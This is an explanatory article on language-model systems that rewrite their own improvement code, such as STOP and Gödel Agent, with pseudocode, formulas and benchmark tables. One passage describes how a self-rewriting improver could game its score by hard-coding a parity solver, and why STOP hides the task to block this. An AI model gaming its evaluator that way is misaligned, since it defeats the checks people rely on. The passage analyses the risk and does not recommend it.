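# Language-model programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure

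## What it means for a program to improve its own improver

A program that calls a language model to improve other programs can also be given its own code to improve. Researchers have built a series of such systems since 2023. Each tries to improve both the solutions to some task, such as code that should run faster, and the procedure that finds those solutions. The researchers hope that a better procedure will find better solutions, and perhaps an even better procedure.

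A language model is a program that takes text, called a prompt, and returns more text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set by training it on a large amount of writing and code. Its replies are partly random, so sending the same prompt ten times usually produces ten different replies. In most experiments on self-rewriting programs, the weights stay fixed throughout a run, so any improvement must be in the code around the model.

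That surrounding code is the scaffold, an ordinary program that calls a language model several times and combines the answers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, prefer the word "harness", which in their usage includes the prompts, stored memory, tools and stopping rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write such a system as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. Improving only the scaffold changes Σ and leaves θ fixed, which they describe as typically faster and easier to reverse than changing the model.

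Suppose a programmer has a function that sorts lists of numbers correctly but slowly. She writes a short scaffold that sends the model the function's source code ten times, each time asking for a faster version. The scaffold runs each reply on a set of test lists, discards any that sort a list wrongly, and returns the fastest of the rest. It compares the replies using a utility function, which is code that gives a candidate solution a numerical score. Here the utility function could return 0 for a function that sorts any list wrongly, and otherwise 1 divided by the running time in seconds. If the old function takes 8 seconds on the test lists and the best rewrite takes 2, they score 0.125 and 0.5, and the rewrite replaces the old function.

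An improver is a scaffold that takes a program and a way of scoring it, and returns a program meant to score higher. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, write this as s′ = I(u, s, L), where the improver I takes a utility function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution s′, ideally with u(s′) well above u(s). Their system starts from an improver much like the programmer's. Because s can be any program, not just a sorting function, it can also be an improver, provided that somebody can say how to score one.

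### Three designs

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to build an agent, ordered by how much of the agent can change. In its notation, π is the policy, the rule the agent uses to solve its task, and t is the step number. In the sorting example, the policy is the sorting function. In the systems researchers have built, the policy is more often itself a scaffold that calls the model to answer questions or edit code.

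A fixed agent keeps the same policy π whatever happens, so π(t+1) = π(t). For example, after a programmer writes and ships a sorting function, she may learn something by timing it, but the function stays the same until she edits it.

An agent with a fixed improver changes its policy by a rule that never changes:

π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t)), where r(t) = U(ℰ, π(t)).

Here ℰ is the environment in which the policy has to perform, U is the utility function, which maps an environment and a policy to a real number, r(t) is the policy's score at step t, and I is the improver. For the sorting function, ℰ is the set of test lists with their correct orderings, U is the scoring rule above, r(0) is 0.125, and I is the ten-rewrites scaffold. Applying I once turns the 8-second function π(0) into the 2-second function π(1), with r(1) = 0.5. Applying it again turns π(1) into π(2), which may be slightly faster.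 The scaffold also has to call U on each of its ten candidates, but the formula treats those calls as part of I. The improver I has no time index because its code is the same on every pass.

In a self-referential agent the improver changes as well:

(π(t+1), I(t+1)) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g), with r(t) as before.

The improver at step t, I(t), appears twice on the right-hand side, once as the program that runs and once among the texts that program reads and may rewrite. This is possible because source code is a file, so a program that can read files can read its own source. The symbol g stands for a high-level goal, which for the programmer might be "make the sorting function as fast as possible without breaking it".

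I(0) is then the scaffold that requests ten rewrites. It takes the sorting function, its own source code, the score 0.125 and the goal, and uses the model to produce a faster sorting function π(1) and a new scaffold I(1). The new scaffold might request five rewrites, time them, then send the two fastest back to the model with their timings and request five more, for the same total of ten requests per pass. I(0) is not used again in the run. I(1) does the rewriting at the next step and may replace itself in turn.

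The score r(t) measures the quality of the policy, not of the improver. If I(1) produces a very fast sorting function, it may search better than I(0) did, or the model may have happened to return a good reply. U, ℰ and g have no time index, so under this formula the agent can change how it searches but not what counts as success. The main distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey is similar. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. An agent that rewrites I but not U fits neither description neatly.

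### The regress of improvers

One reason to change an improver is that a fixed one cannot overcome its own limitations. The ten-rewrites scaffold draws ten independent replies from the model. It never shows the model how long a candidate took to run, never combines good ideas from different replies, and discards the second-best candidate even when a small repair would have made it the best. Running the scaffold again fixes none of these problems. Even if it produces a sorting function that is four times as fast, the scaffold is no better at getting code out of a model.

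The programmer could write a second scaffold, J, to rewrite I. J might request ten new versions of I, try each on a few slow functions and keep the version that yields the fastest results. Now I can change, but J cannot, and J has all the faults of the original I, since its replies are independent and it makes no use of near misses. She could write a K to rewrite J, and so on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a fixed higher-level system can improve the one below it only within the bounds of its own design, and that adding another level "merely shifts the issue upward", which leads to an infinite regress. The paper's solution is to put the improver inside the same editable program that it improves, so that the program can edit every improver.

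This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that self-reference produces better programs. A fixed improver that passes on whatever code a language model writes could return any program, and the best possible sorting function might appear among the model's first ten replies. The fixed design limits the chance of finding a good program within a given number of model calls, and experiments are needed to measure how much a changing improver raises that chance. Even with self-reference, the human-written seed I(0) still influences the run because it writes I(1), and if the model's weights are fixed, every later improver calls the same model. The formula also does not guarantee that I(1) is better at rewriting than I(0), and if I(1) is worse, it still makes the next rewrite.

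### From Good to the Gödel machine

The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In his abstract, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines but declined to guess on what principles. He offered no algorithm. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, built in the early 1980s, came closer to one by storing its own problem-solving rules as objects that it could edit and test. According to Ren and colleagues, however, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules by hand.

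In his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a learning system should solve each problem, improve its strategies for solving it, then improve how it makes those improvements, and so on. In later slides, Schmidhuber (2017) summarised the method as genetic programming applied to itself. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, varies them, and lets the better-scoring ones leave descendants. When applied to itself, it also evolves the programs that do the varying. The slides present the thesis as the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI, and the survey by Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, gives it similar credit. Schmidhuber was more modest in the thesis itself, writing that the computers available to him fell clearly short of what one of his two approaches would need.

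His best-known proposal came sixteen years later. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver and, alongside it, a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the utility function, whatever is known about the environment, and the initial software, the searcher included. In the typical case the utility is the expected total of all rewards from now until the machine's life ends:

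u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

In this formula s is the machine's present state, which contains all of its code, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, and E takes the average over what the environment may do, weighted by probability. The searcher produces pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until one of the proofs ends in a theorem of this form:

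u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present code).

Only then does the machine run the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, even the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of keeping the present code. Keeping that code means continuing to search, so this utility already includes the value of any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for another, and in that sense Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The inequality also avoids the regress. Because u covers the rest of the machine's life, a proof that a rewrite raises u already accounts for every further rewrite that the new code will make, so one proof is enough for all the levels I, J, K and upwards.

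### Tests in place of proofs

Some of these proofs would be short. Schmidhuber points out that if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the machine need not calculate either utility, because it may be easy to show that the gain over a long lifetime outweighs the brief time spent on the switch. The programmer's scaffold is harder. To prove that I(1) beats I(0), the machine would have to derive how good a model's sorting functions will be with and without timings in the prompt. A language model is a calculation with some randomness added, so axioms could in principle describe it completely. But nobody has a theory that predicts the average quality of a model's replies from its weights more quickly than running the model and checking the replies. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, make the wider point that formal proofs are difficult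 to obtain for any learning system whose evaluation relies on noisy observations.

Searching for the proof can take a very long time. Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that generate proofs and divides its time among them by prior probability, which can be K^(−l) for a program of l instructions drawn from K possible ones. It is guaranteed to finish within a constant multiple of the time that the right program would need on its own, but the constant is on the order of K^l, or 10^50 for a program of fifty instructions drawn from a set of ten. Schmidhuber expects useful rewrites of the searcher to reduce such constants, but the machine has to find the first of those rewrites using the original searcher.

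The Gödel machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The machine cannot adopt a helpful rewrite if no proof of its usefulness exists, and a real machine, with limited time and memory, also has to skip rewrites whose proofs it cannot find. Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits. That is true when they try to prove things, but programmers seldom prove that a new version of their code is better than the old one and instead run both to compare them.

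The later systems also rely on tests rather than proofs. Zhang and colleagues regard Gödel machines as impractical in real-world settings, so they evaluate each modified agent on tasks. Zelikman and colleagues do not attempt to prove that their model's rewrites are optimal, and Gödel Agent, though inspired by Schmidhuber's machine, relies on measured scores. Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already used testing in the 1990s. Their success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself, then undid any modification that had not led to a measured, lasting increase in the rate of reward.

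A test is weaker evidence than a proof, and testing improvers can take many model calls. Suppose the programmer tries each of ten candidate replacements for her scaffold on the same five slow functions. At ten model calls per trial, she uses 500 calls, and her results cover only those five functions and the replies the model happened to give. They don't show how well the winner will rewrite itself later, which Schmidhuber's theorem would have covered. Wu and colleagues look for a method between testing and proof. Theirs accepts a rewrite only on a statistical certificate of improvement. As long as its assumptions hold, the probability of ever accepting a rewrite that is no improvement stays below a level the user chooses. The drawbacks are that the method requires more tests and rejects some real improvements.

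## How the Self-Taught Optimizer works and what it achieved

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, evaluates a rewrite by running it and averaging a few scores. Zelikman and colleagues presented it in 2023 as the first use of language models for recursively self-improving code generation. The main experiments used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021.

### The seed improver

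A run starts from a Python function of about twenty lines. In outline, it does this:

```
improve(solution, utility, model):
    prompt   = code of solution + description of utility + request for a better version
    n        = replies allowed per call, or scoring calls allowed, whichever is smaller
    replies  = n replies from model to the same prompt
    programs = the code found in each reply
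    return the program with the highest utility
```

The three inputs are the s, u and L of the formula s′ = I(u, s, L). The prompt opens by casting the model as an expert programmer especially skilled at optimising algorithms. It then includes the source code of the current solution, the text of the score function, and a request for an improved solution whose main change is new and non-trivial. The model must propose an idea before it writes any code.

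The next line sets the number of replies, n, to no more than the number of programs the function's budget of scoring calls allows it to score. The function then sends the same prompt n times in a single batch, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's replies are, and at zero the n replies would be almost identical, leaving little to choose from. A helper function extracts the code from each reply, and the last line scores every program and returns the best.

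The seed improver has some obvious weaknesses. It compares the new programs only with one another, never with the solution it started from, so it returns one of them even if all are worse than the original. It also calls the model only once, for six replies, although the limits given by Zelikman and colleagues allow six calls with up to six replies each, or thirty-six in all.

Zelikman and colleagues kept the seed simple to leave the model free to be creative and to keep prompts short, because longer prompts cost more. Self-improvement also makes prompts confusing, since a program that contains a prompt has to go inside another prompt. They tried several variants and kept the one that, by their informal judgement, led GPT-4 to propose the most novel improvers. An earlier variant did not mention that the model could send prompts in batches. Batching mattered because GPT-4 was slow to reply,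 and separate calls would have made the runs too long.

### Scoring an improver

Before the seed can work on its own code, somebody has to supply a utility function for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by the programs it produces. They take a collection D of tasks, where each task is a pair (u, s) of a utility function and a starting program. They run the improver once on each task and average the scores of the programs that come back:

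û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over all pairs (u, s) in D.

This average is the meta-utility. If D holds three tasks and the improver returns programs that score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, its meta-utility is 0.7. The tasks in D are a sample from a wider distribution, and the researchers use û to estimate the improver's expected score over that whole distribution. They support this with a theoretical analysis of how far the estimate can differ from the expected score.

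With û in hand, a round of self-improvement is a single function call:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L).

The improver from the previous round takes the meta-utility as its utility function and its own source code as its starting solution. Its output becomes the new improver. The researchers repeat this for a preset number of rounds.

An improver gets a high meta-utility by improving ordinary task programs, but in the next round it must improve an improver. Zelikman and colleagues argue from intuition that an improver that does well on tasks is more likely to be a good scaffold in general, and so more likely to do well on its own code. They also expect that selecting for gains over one round will tend to bring gains over several. Both expectations are plausible, but the algorithm doesn't test them. It also doesn't compare the new improver with the old one, unless the old improver's own code does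 so.

### The utility as a function and as text

Every utility in STOP has two parts, a function that returns a number and a string that describes the function. The last line of the seed improver uses the function to rank newly generated programs. The model takes only text, so it receives the string, which in most cases is the function's source code, lightly edited.

The model proposed non-trivial improvements less often when Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code in the utility description with English alone. The description also states the budget, such as how long a program may run or how many times an improver may call the model. The researchers first put these limits in the seed improver's prompt, but that prompt is part of the code being revised, and later versions dropped them. The utility description is outside the code that the model is allowed to rewrite, but the researchers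 note that this puts the limits some distance from the code they apply to, and the model may be less likely to use them.

The string does not have to match the function exactly. The researchers left out logging code and random seeds, and showed the model a simpler way of enforcing time limits than the one they used. For their main task, the printed description averages over three problem instances, but the experiment used twenty.

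### One complete round

In the main experiment, the task is to write a program that solves learning parity with noise, a puzzle about strings of bits. D contains five identical copies of this task, so the average over tasks is an average over five attempts at it. The researchers wanted this average because the model's replies vary between attempts.

The first round begins when a short driver program calls I(0) on I(0)'s own source code. I(0) builds its usual prompt, with its full source code in the place for the current solution and the description of û in the place for the score function. The request for a better solution therefore appears in the prompt twice, once as the actual request and once as a string inside I(0)'s source code, with variable names in curly brackets where a solution and a score function would go.

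The description of û shows the model much of how improvers will be tested. Each candidate will run five times on a program called `algorithm_str`, and its score will be the average of the five results. In each run, it may call the language model at most six times, with at most six samples per call. The description also includes û's own limit of 37 calls, one more than six times six. But it imports the task program and the task's utility function by name from other files, so the model sees their names but not their contents, and nothing in the prompt mentions bits or parity.

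Suppose that I(0) may again request six replies. GPT-4 then returns six candidate improvers, each with its own idea for searching better. I(0) passes each one to û, which loads the candidate's code, gives it a fresh allowance of model calls and runs it on the starting program for the parity task. The prompts in these tests do contain the parity program and its score function, because the candidate needs them to improve the program. They go to the same model, but in separate calls, and a model with fixed weights retains nothing between calls. The task's utility function scores the parity program that the candidate returns, and û repeats the test until it has five scores to average. If a candidate's code fails to load, it scores zero for that test. After thirty tests, I(0) returns the candidate with the highest average, which becomes I(1).

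In the second round, I(1) uses its own method to improve its own code. If I(1) sends three batches of prompts where I(0) sent one, the second round has three times as many new improvers to choose from. A gain in one round can help the next only in this way, because the parity programs from the tests aren't carried over and every test starts again from the same simple program. So a rise in û from one round to the next can't come from a better starting point on the task.

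Hiding the parity task from the model while it rewrites the improver prevents a shortcut. If the model could read the task, the easiest way to raise û would be to write a good parity solver into the improver and return it every time. That improver would be useless for anything else, including its own next revision. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the model cannot directly optimise the improver for the task. Selection can still tailor the improver to parity to some extent, because the candidate that does best on parity goes through to the next round, and it may have won by using a strategy that suits parity more than other problems.

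### How the cost multiplies

Each call to û in the outer loop starts a complete search in the inner loop, running an improver five times. Each run may use up to 36 replies from the model, so one call can use 180. If the seed's six candidates each use six replies per run, as the seed does, testing all of them in the first round also takes 180 replies. If an improver instead wrote 36 new improvers, and each of those used all 36 replies in every run, testing them would take 36 × 180 = 6,480 replies. Zelikman and colleagues report that in practice a round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per run.

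They write the cost of a round as

O((budget_u + budget_L) × budget_û),

where budget_u is the number of times an improver may call the task's utility function, budget_L the number of times it may call the model, and budget_û the number of improvers that a round may score. The O means "up to a constant factor", which here absorbs the five repetitions. Extra rounds only add to the bill, so ten rounds cost about ten times as much as one. An extra level would multiply it. To score an improver by how well it improves other improvers, each test would have to contain something like a full round, with thousands of calls of its own. The first version of the Zelikman and colleagues paper mentions a meta-utility that covers both jobs and notes that it is more expensive to evaluate. This is a practical reason for the substitution that the researchers defend by intuition.

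"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation" describes the whole procedure as "pre-optimization", a search that is run once to produce an improver for use on many tasks. That only makes sense if the final improver takes much less compute to run than the search that found it.

The computation required also limits which tasks the method can learn from. A utility function that takes an hour to run is impractical if a round needs thousands of scores. Ordinary coding benchmarks were also poorly suited. An answer to a single problem is either right or wrong, which gives a very noisy score, and running every candidate improver on a whole benchmark would have taken too much computation. The researchers wanted a task that was hard, quick to score and obscure enough that the model was unlikely to have read many solutions online.

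### Learning parity with noise

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In this puzzle, the label of each string is the parity of only some of its positions, and the solver does not know which. Suppose the strings have four bits and the hidden positions are 1 and 3. The noise flips an occasional label, as in the third row:

| String | Bits at positions 1 and 3 | True label | Label the solver receives |
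|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0101 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solver has to use these examples to predict the true labels of new strings. This is easy without noise. Suppose h₁ is 1 if position 1 is among the hidden positions and 0 if it is not, and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄. Each example then gives an equation in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. With the true labels, the four rows give h₁ + h₃ = 0, h₁ + h₂ = 1, h₂ + h₃ + h₄ = 1 and h₂ + h₄ = 0. The last two give h₃ = 1, so h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and h₄ = 0, which correctly identifies the hidden positions as 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, works for strings of any length.

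With the flipped label, the third equation becomes h₂ + h₃ + h₄ = 0. The same steps now give h₃ = 0, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and h₄ = 1. One wrong label has moved the answer from positions 1 and 3 to positions 2 and 4, and the wrong answer fits all four examples. For long strings, computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method can overcome the noise.

Zelikman and colleagues used strings of 10 bits, and in each puzzle every position had a 30% chance of being one of the hidden ones. The solver received 100 labelled strings, with a small amount of noise (5% of labels in the printed description), and had to label 20 new ones. Its score was the share it labelled correctly, so guessing scores about 50%. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of hidden positions, so a short program can check every one against the 100 examples. At 5% noise, the right set will agree with about 95 labels and a wrong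 one with about 50, so this program should score close to 100%. Improvers that average around 60% are therefore mostly returning programs that do not use this method or do not finish running it within the time limit.

### Results with GPT-4

During a run, the task's utility function averaged a program's accuracy over 20 instances of the puzzle. The researchers then evaluated the improvers on 50 new instances. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck, and testing on new instances removes that advantage. The new instances are still the same kind of puzzle, so the test can't show whether an improver works well on other tasks.

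The seed improver had a meta-utility of 61% with GPT-4. Over five independent runs, the mean on the new instances rose through the first three rounds of self-improvement. When Zelikman and colleagues repeated the experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the mean fell.

A single run can get worse at some steps even when the mean across runs rises. Zelikman and colleagues give two reasons: every evaluation depends on the model's random replies, and an improver that is better at the task need not be better at improving itself. A parity solver is a short piece of numerical code, while an improver contains a prompt template inside a string, so an editing strategy that works on the solver may well break the improver. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so when a bad rewrite wins a round, there is no older version to return to. The researchers acknowledge that this can lead to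 further decline. Five runs is also a small sample for a process with this much randomness.

The paper includes two simple baselines, each averaged over ten runs. In the "chain-of-thought" baseline, the seed improver makes one attempt and returns it without scoring it. (Chain of thought means having a model write out its reasoning before its answer.) The resulting programs that ran without an error averaged 57.7%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. With the errors included, the average was 49.6%, no better than guessing. If a program that fails scores zero, about one attempt in seven failed. Much of the benefit of the seed improver's six attempts may therefore come from discarding the broken ones.

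The other baseline is a greedy iterative improver, which makes as many model calls as it is allowed, keeps the best result, and repeats from there until the budget runs out. It scored 64.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, which is about three points above the seed improver's 61%. Part of that gain came simply from using the budget that the seed leaves unused. Because this baseline is the seed improver inside a loop, which a programmer could add in a line or two, 64.2% is a fairer standard than 61% for judging a self-written improver.

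*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which counts STOP among the systems that improve code while the model stays fixed, distinguishes rewriting the scaffold from using extra computing at the time of use, which searches within what the model and scaffold already allow. The two are hard to separate in STOP, because one of the easiest ways to rewrite the seed improver is to make it call the model more often. Some of STOP's gains may therefore come from the extra computing. According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that automatic evolution of scaffolds does not consistently beat spending more computing on each problem when both have the same feedback and budget. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that the scaffolds GPT-4 wrote in STOP were better than those that experts build by hand.

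### Transfer to other tasks

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether an improver also works on problems that played no part in its development. They took one of the better-performing improvers from the parity experiment, after four rounds of self-improvement, and ran it unchanged on five new tasks. The table gives the score of each task's starting program and the average score of the programs that each improver returned.

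| Task | Starting program | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

In string grid distance, a task from a programming competition, the program receives a string of As and Bs and has to find another string at a given distance from it, under an unusual definition of distance. In quadratic assignment, the program allocates facilities to locations when some pairs of facilities exchange more traffic than others. The modified version adds a preference for placing each facility at each location. In 3-SAT, the program has to choose true or false for each variable in a long logical formula so that every clause holds. In max-cut, it has to divide a network into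 two groups so that the links between the groups have as much total weight as possible. Parity without noise is the earlier puzzle with every label correct.

The four-round improver beat the seed on all five tasks, with gains ranging from 1.5 points on quadratic assignment to 53.9 on 3-SAT. The percentages do not all measure the same thing. The first version of the paper by Zelikman and colleagues lists the max-cut results as 587.2 and 742.7, which are average cut weights on an arbitrary scale, so the 74.2% for max-cut is not a success rate.

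The 3-SAT figures are also easy to misread, because in the published utility code an error on any one of the 100 formulas sets the whole score to zero. The starting program returns nothing when it runs out of steps, and the checking code treats that as an error. A program that solved 99 formulas and gave up on the last would therefore score 0%. A small repair can raise a program's score from zero to a high value, so an improver's average score depends heavily on how often at least one of its replies contains that repair.

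That makes the number of replies important. The four-round improver sends three batches of prompts, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and returns the best program from all of them, while the seed sends one batch of the same size. If each use of the seed on 3-SAT either succeeds completely or fails, with a 21.2% chance of success, then three independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.788³, or about 51%. The four-round improver reached 75.1%. On parity without noise, if a program either solves the puzzle or guesses, the seed's 59.3% corresponds to an 18.6% chance of solving it. Three tries would raise the average to about 73%, and the four-round improver reached 81.7%. On these crude assumptions, a little over half of the gain on both tasks could come from sending three times as many prompts. The rest might come from the range of temperatures or the changed wording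 of the prompt, or the assumptions may be wrong. The comparison includes only the seed; running the greedy baseline on the same five tasks would have helped to test this.

Using more of the allowed budget is still a real improvement to a scaffold, and GPT-4 made this change without seeing the tasks on which it later helped. But the table covers only one improver, which the researchers chose because it had done well on noisy parity. That choice doesn't directly inflate its scores on the other tasks, although parity without noise is closely related. With only the selected improver included, the table doesn't show how a typical four-round improver would perform, or how often a run ends with one that transfers at all. An average over all five runs would have shown this.

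The choice of tasks also had some influence on the results. Zelikman and colleagues set the difficulty of each task so that the seed improver could sometimes raise the score but the model would not solve the problem immediately. Extra attempts help on such tasks because each attempt could succeed but is far from certain to. The same improver would have helped much less on problems where GPT-4 almost never or almost always writes a good program. The transfer test also applies the improver only to task programs, so it does not show whether the four-round improver is any better than the seed at rewriting improvers.

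## Gödel Agent, a program that rewrites itself while running

In STOP, a short driver program that the model may not rewrite sets the same order of steps for every run. Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent drops most of this fixed order. The language model chooses each step from a short list of actions, such as reading code, running a test or replacing a function, and it may also rewrite the code that carries out its choices. The policy, which solves the tasks, and the improver are parts of one running program, and the model can edit either.

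### The main function

The agent's main function calls itself. In outline, it does this:

```
self_improve(policy, code, score, goal):
    actions = the model's list of next actions, given the policy, code, score and goal
    for each action in actions:
        inspect:   code = the agent's present code, read from memory
        test:      score = utility of the present policy
        update:    policy, code = the new code from the model
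        continue:  policy, code = self_improve(policy, code, score, goal)
    return policy, code
```

Before the first call, the program reads its own code and scores the starting policy. Yin and colleagues split the work in the outline between two functions. One asks the model for a list of actions, and the other carries them out. Together they form the improver I(t) in the earlier formula. An update can replace both functions, so the model can also add new kinds of action or rewrite the existing four.

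The recursive call lets the program switch to a new improver while running. Each time the main function calls itself, the program looks up the function's current version, so a version the model has just written runs next. If the function were a single long loop, it would keep running its old code even after an update.

Gödel Agent's goal prompt describes the model as a self-evolving agent inside a running Python program, with access to all of the program's functions and variables. As Yin and colleagues say, the prompt contains nothing about the tasks, which the agent learns about only from test results, but it does contain advice about designing agents. It recommends having several copies of a model debate an answer, asking for general principles before details, and giving copies of the model different roles. All three are established designs that the researchers also use as baselines. The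 prompt also instructs the model to analyse before acting, and to test the policy only after successfully changing it.

### Replacing a function in memory

When a Python program starts, it loads its source code into memory. From then on, a function's name is an entry in a table that points to the function's code, and the program looks up the name at each call. Other code can point the name somewhere else while the program is running, which programmers call monkey patching. Here is a small example:

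```
def voting_solver(task):
    answers = [ask_model(task) for i in range(5)]
    return most_common(answers)

agent_module.solver = voting_solver
```

In Gödel Agent, `solver` is the policy. Suppose the agent replaces a `solver` that asks the model once with one that asks it five times and returns the most common answer. Every later call will use the new code, but a call already under way will finish with the old code.

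Gödel Agent's changes take effect without a restart, so it keeps its record of the run, the libraries it has loaded and any prompts it has built. If it instead wrote the new function to its source file and restarted, it would lose whatever it had not saved. After a few patches, the source file no longer matches the running program, so the agent inspects its code in memory.

One advantage of restarting is that a small launcher can check that the new version starts properly and go back to the previous file if it does not. A patch in memory replaces a working function immediately, and the old version is lost unless the program has kept a copy.

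### One pass, with an error

Yin and colleagues print one of the model's analyses from a run on maths problems in several languages. At that point, the policy makes a single call to the model, requires a whole number as the answer, and has scored 45% on the validation questions, which the agent may use for testing during a run. The analysis attributes this score to the whole-number requirement, missed reasoning steps, and confusion over problems not in English. The suggested changes are a second call to check the reasoning, more careful reading of the answer, translation into English, and worked examples taken from problems the policy got right.

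Suppose the model now lists three actions: update the policy, test it, continue. The new policy collects several answers and counts them with `Counter`, a standard Python tool, but the model has forgotten the line that imports it. The update still succeeds, because Python does not check such names when it defines a function. The error appears during the test, when the new policy first tries to count. (If the code had broken Python's grammar, say with a missing bracket, the update itself would have failed and the old policy would have stayed in place.)

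An uncaught error would end the program, so Gödel Agent's error handler catches it, skips the rest of the list, and starts the next step with the error message in the model's input. The model reads that `Counter` is undefined, adds the import, and tests again. This time the policy gets a score, which might be above or below 45%, and the model uses it to choose what to do next.

The agent keeps a growing history of the run, which the model can draw on at each step. Because the model's weights are fixed, it can learn from an edit that failed ten steps ago only through this history. In STOP, by contrast, the model sees earlier attempts only if an improver passes them on.

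### No proof, and no required test

Gödel Agent changes its code whenever the model generates an edit, without first requiring a proof as the Gödel machine it is named after does. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), the benchmark gains of such systems do not by themselves show that they have improved at anything else.

In Gödel Agent's published algorithm, an update overwrites the old code at once, and testing is a separate action that the model may choose afterwards. An edit can therefore stay in place without a good test result. STOP's seed improver, by contrast, scores its candidates before returning one of them. Yin and colleagues say on their project page that Gödel Agent keeps improvements and rolls back regressions, but the published algorithm has no such step. The goal prompt advises the model to backtrack if a bug persists,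 and the model could use the available history to write out an earlier version again, but it doesn't have to.

Yin and colleagues also call Gödel Agent the first self-improving agent in which the language model determines the utility function. Yet in their algorithm, people supply the utility function as an input, and in the benchmark experiments it measures how well the policy answers questions with known answers.

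### Meta Agent Search

The main comparison is with Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. It uses the fixed-improver design. A meta agent, a language model inside a human-written procedure, writes new task agents, but the search never rewrites that procedure.

The search can begin with an archive of hand-designed agents. At each iteration, the meta agent sees the archive, describes an idea for a new agent, writes it as a single Python function, and reviews the result twice to make sure it is novel. The program then tests the new agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The program then adds the new agent and its score to the archive.

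The archive is useful because it keeps ideas from agents that scored poorly. Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations on simple puzzles from ARC, a test of working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The best agent combined three ideas about feedback from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had led to a high score at the time.

Meta Agent Search and Gödel Agent differ in more than self-reference. Meta Agent Search builds an archive of separate designs, while Gödel Agent repeatedly edits a single program and carries its history forward. If Gödel Agent scores higher, its ability to edit its own improver is only one possible reason.

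### The benchmark experiment

Yin and colleagues used four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues had already used. DROP tests reading comprehension, MGSM tests maths in several languages, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Every run started from chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the questions. In these runs the agent could not switch the policy to a stronger model or use the internet. The researchers lifted both restrictions in a separate experiment.

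The researchers ran the agent independently six times on each benchmark, and a complete run had 30 iterations. The agent tested its policies on 128 validation questions, and the researchers measured final accuracy on 800 others. GPQA is smaller, so they used 32 questions for validation and 166 for the final test, and repeated the evaluation five times. The table shows percentages, except for DROP, where it shows an F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

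| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 80.9 ± 0.8 |
| MGSM | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 |
| MMLU | 65.4 ± 3.3 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 70.9 ± 3.1 |
| GPQA | 29.2 ± 3.1 | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 34.9 ± 3.3 |

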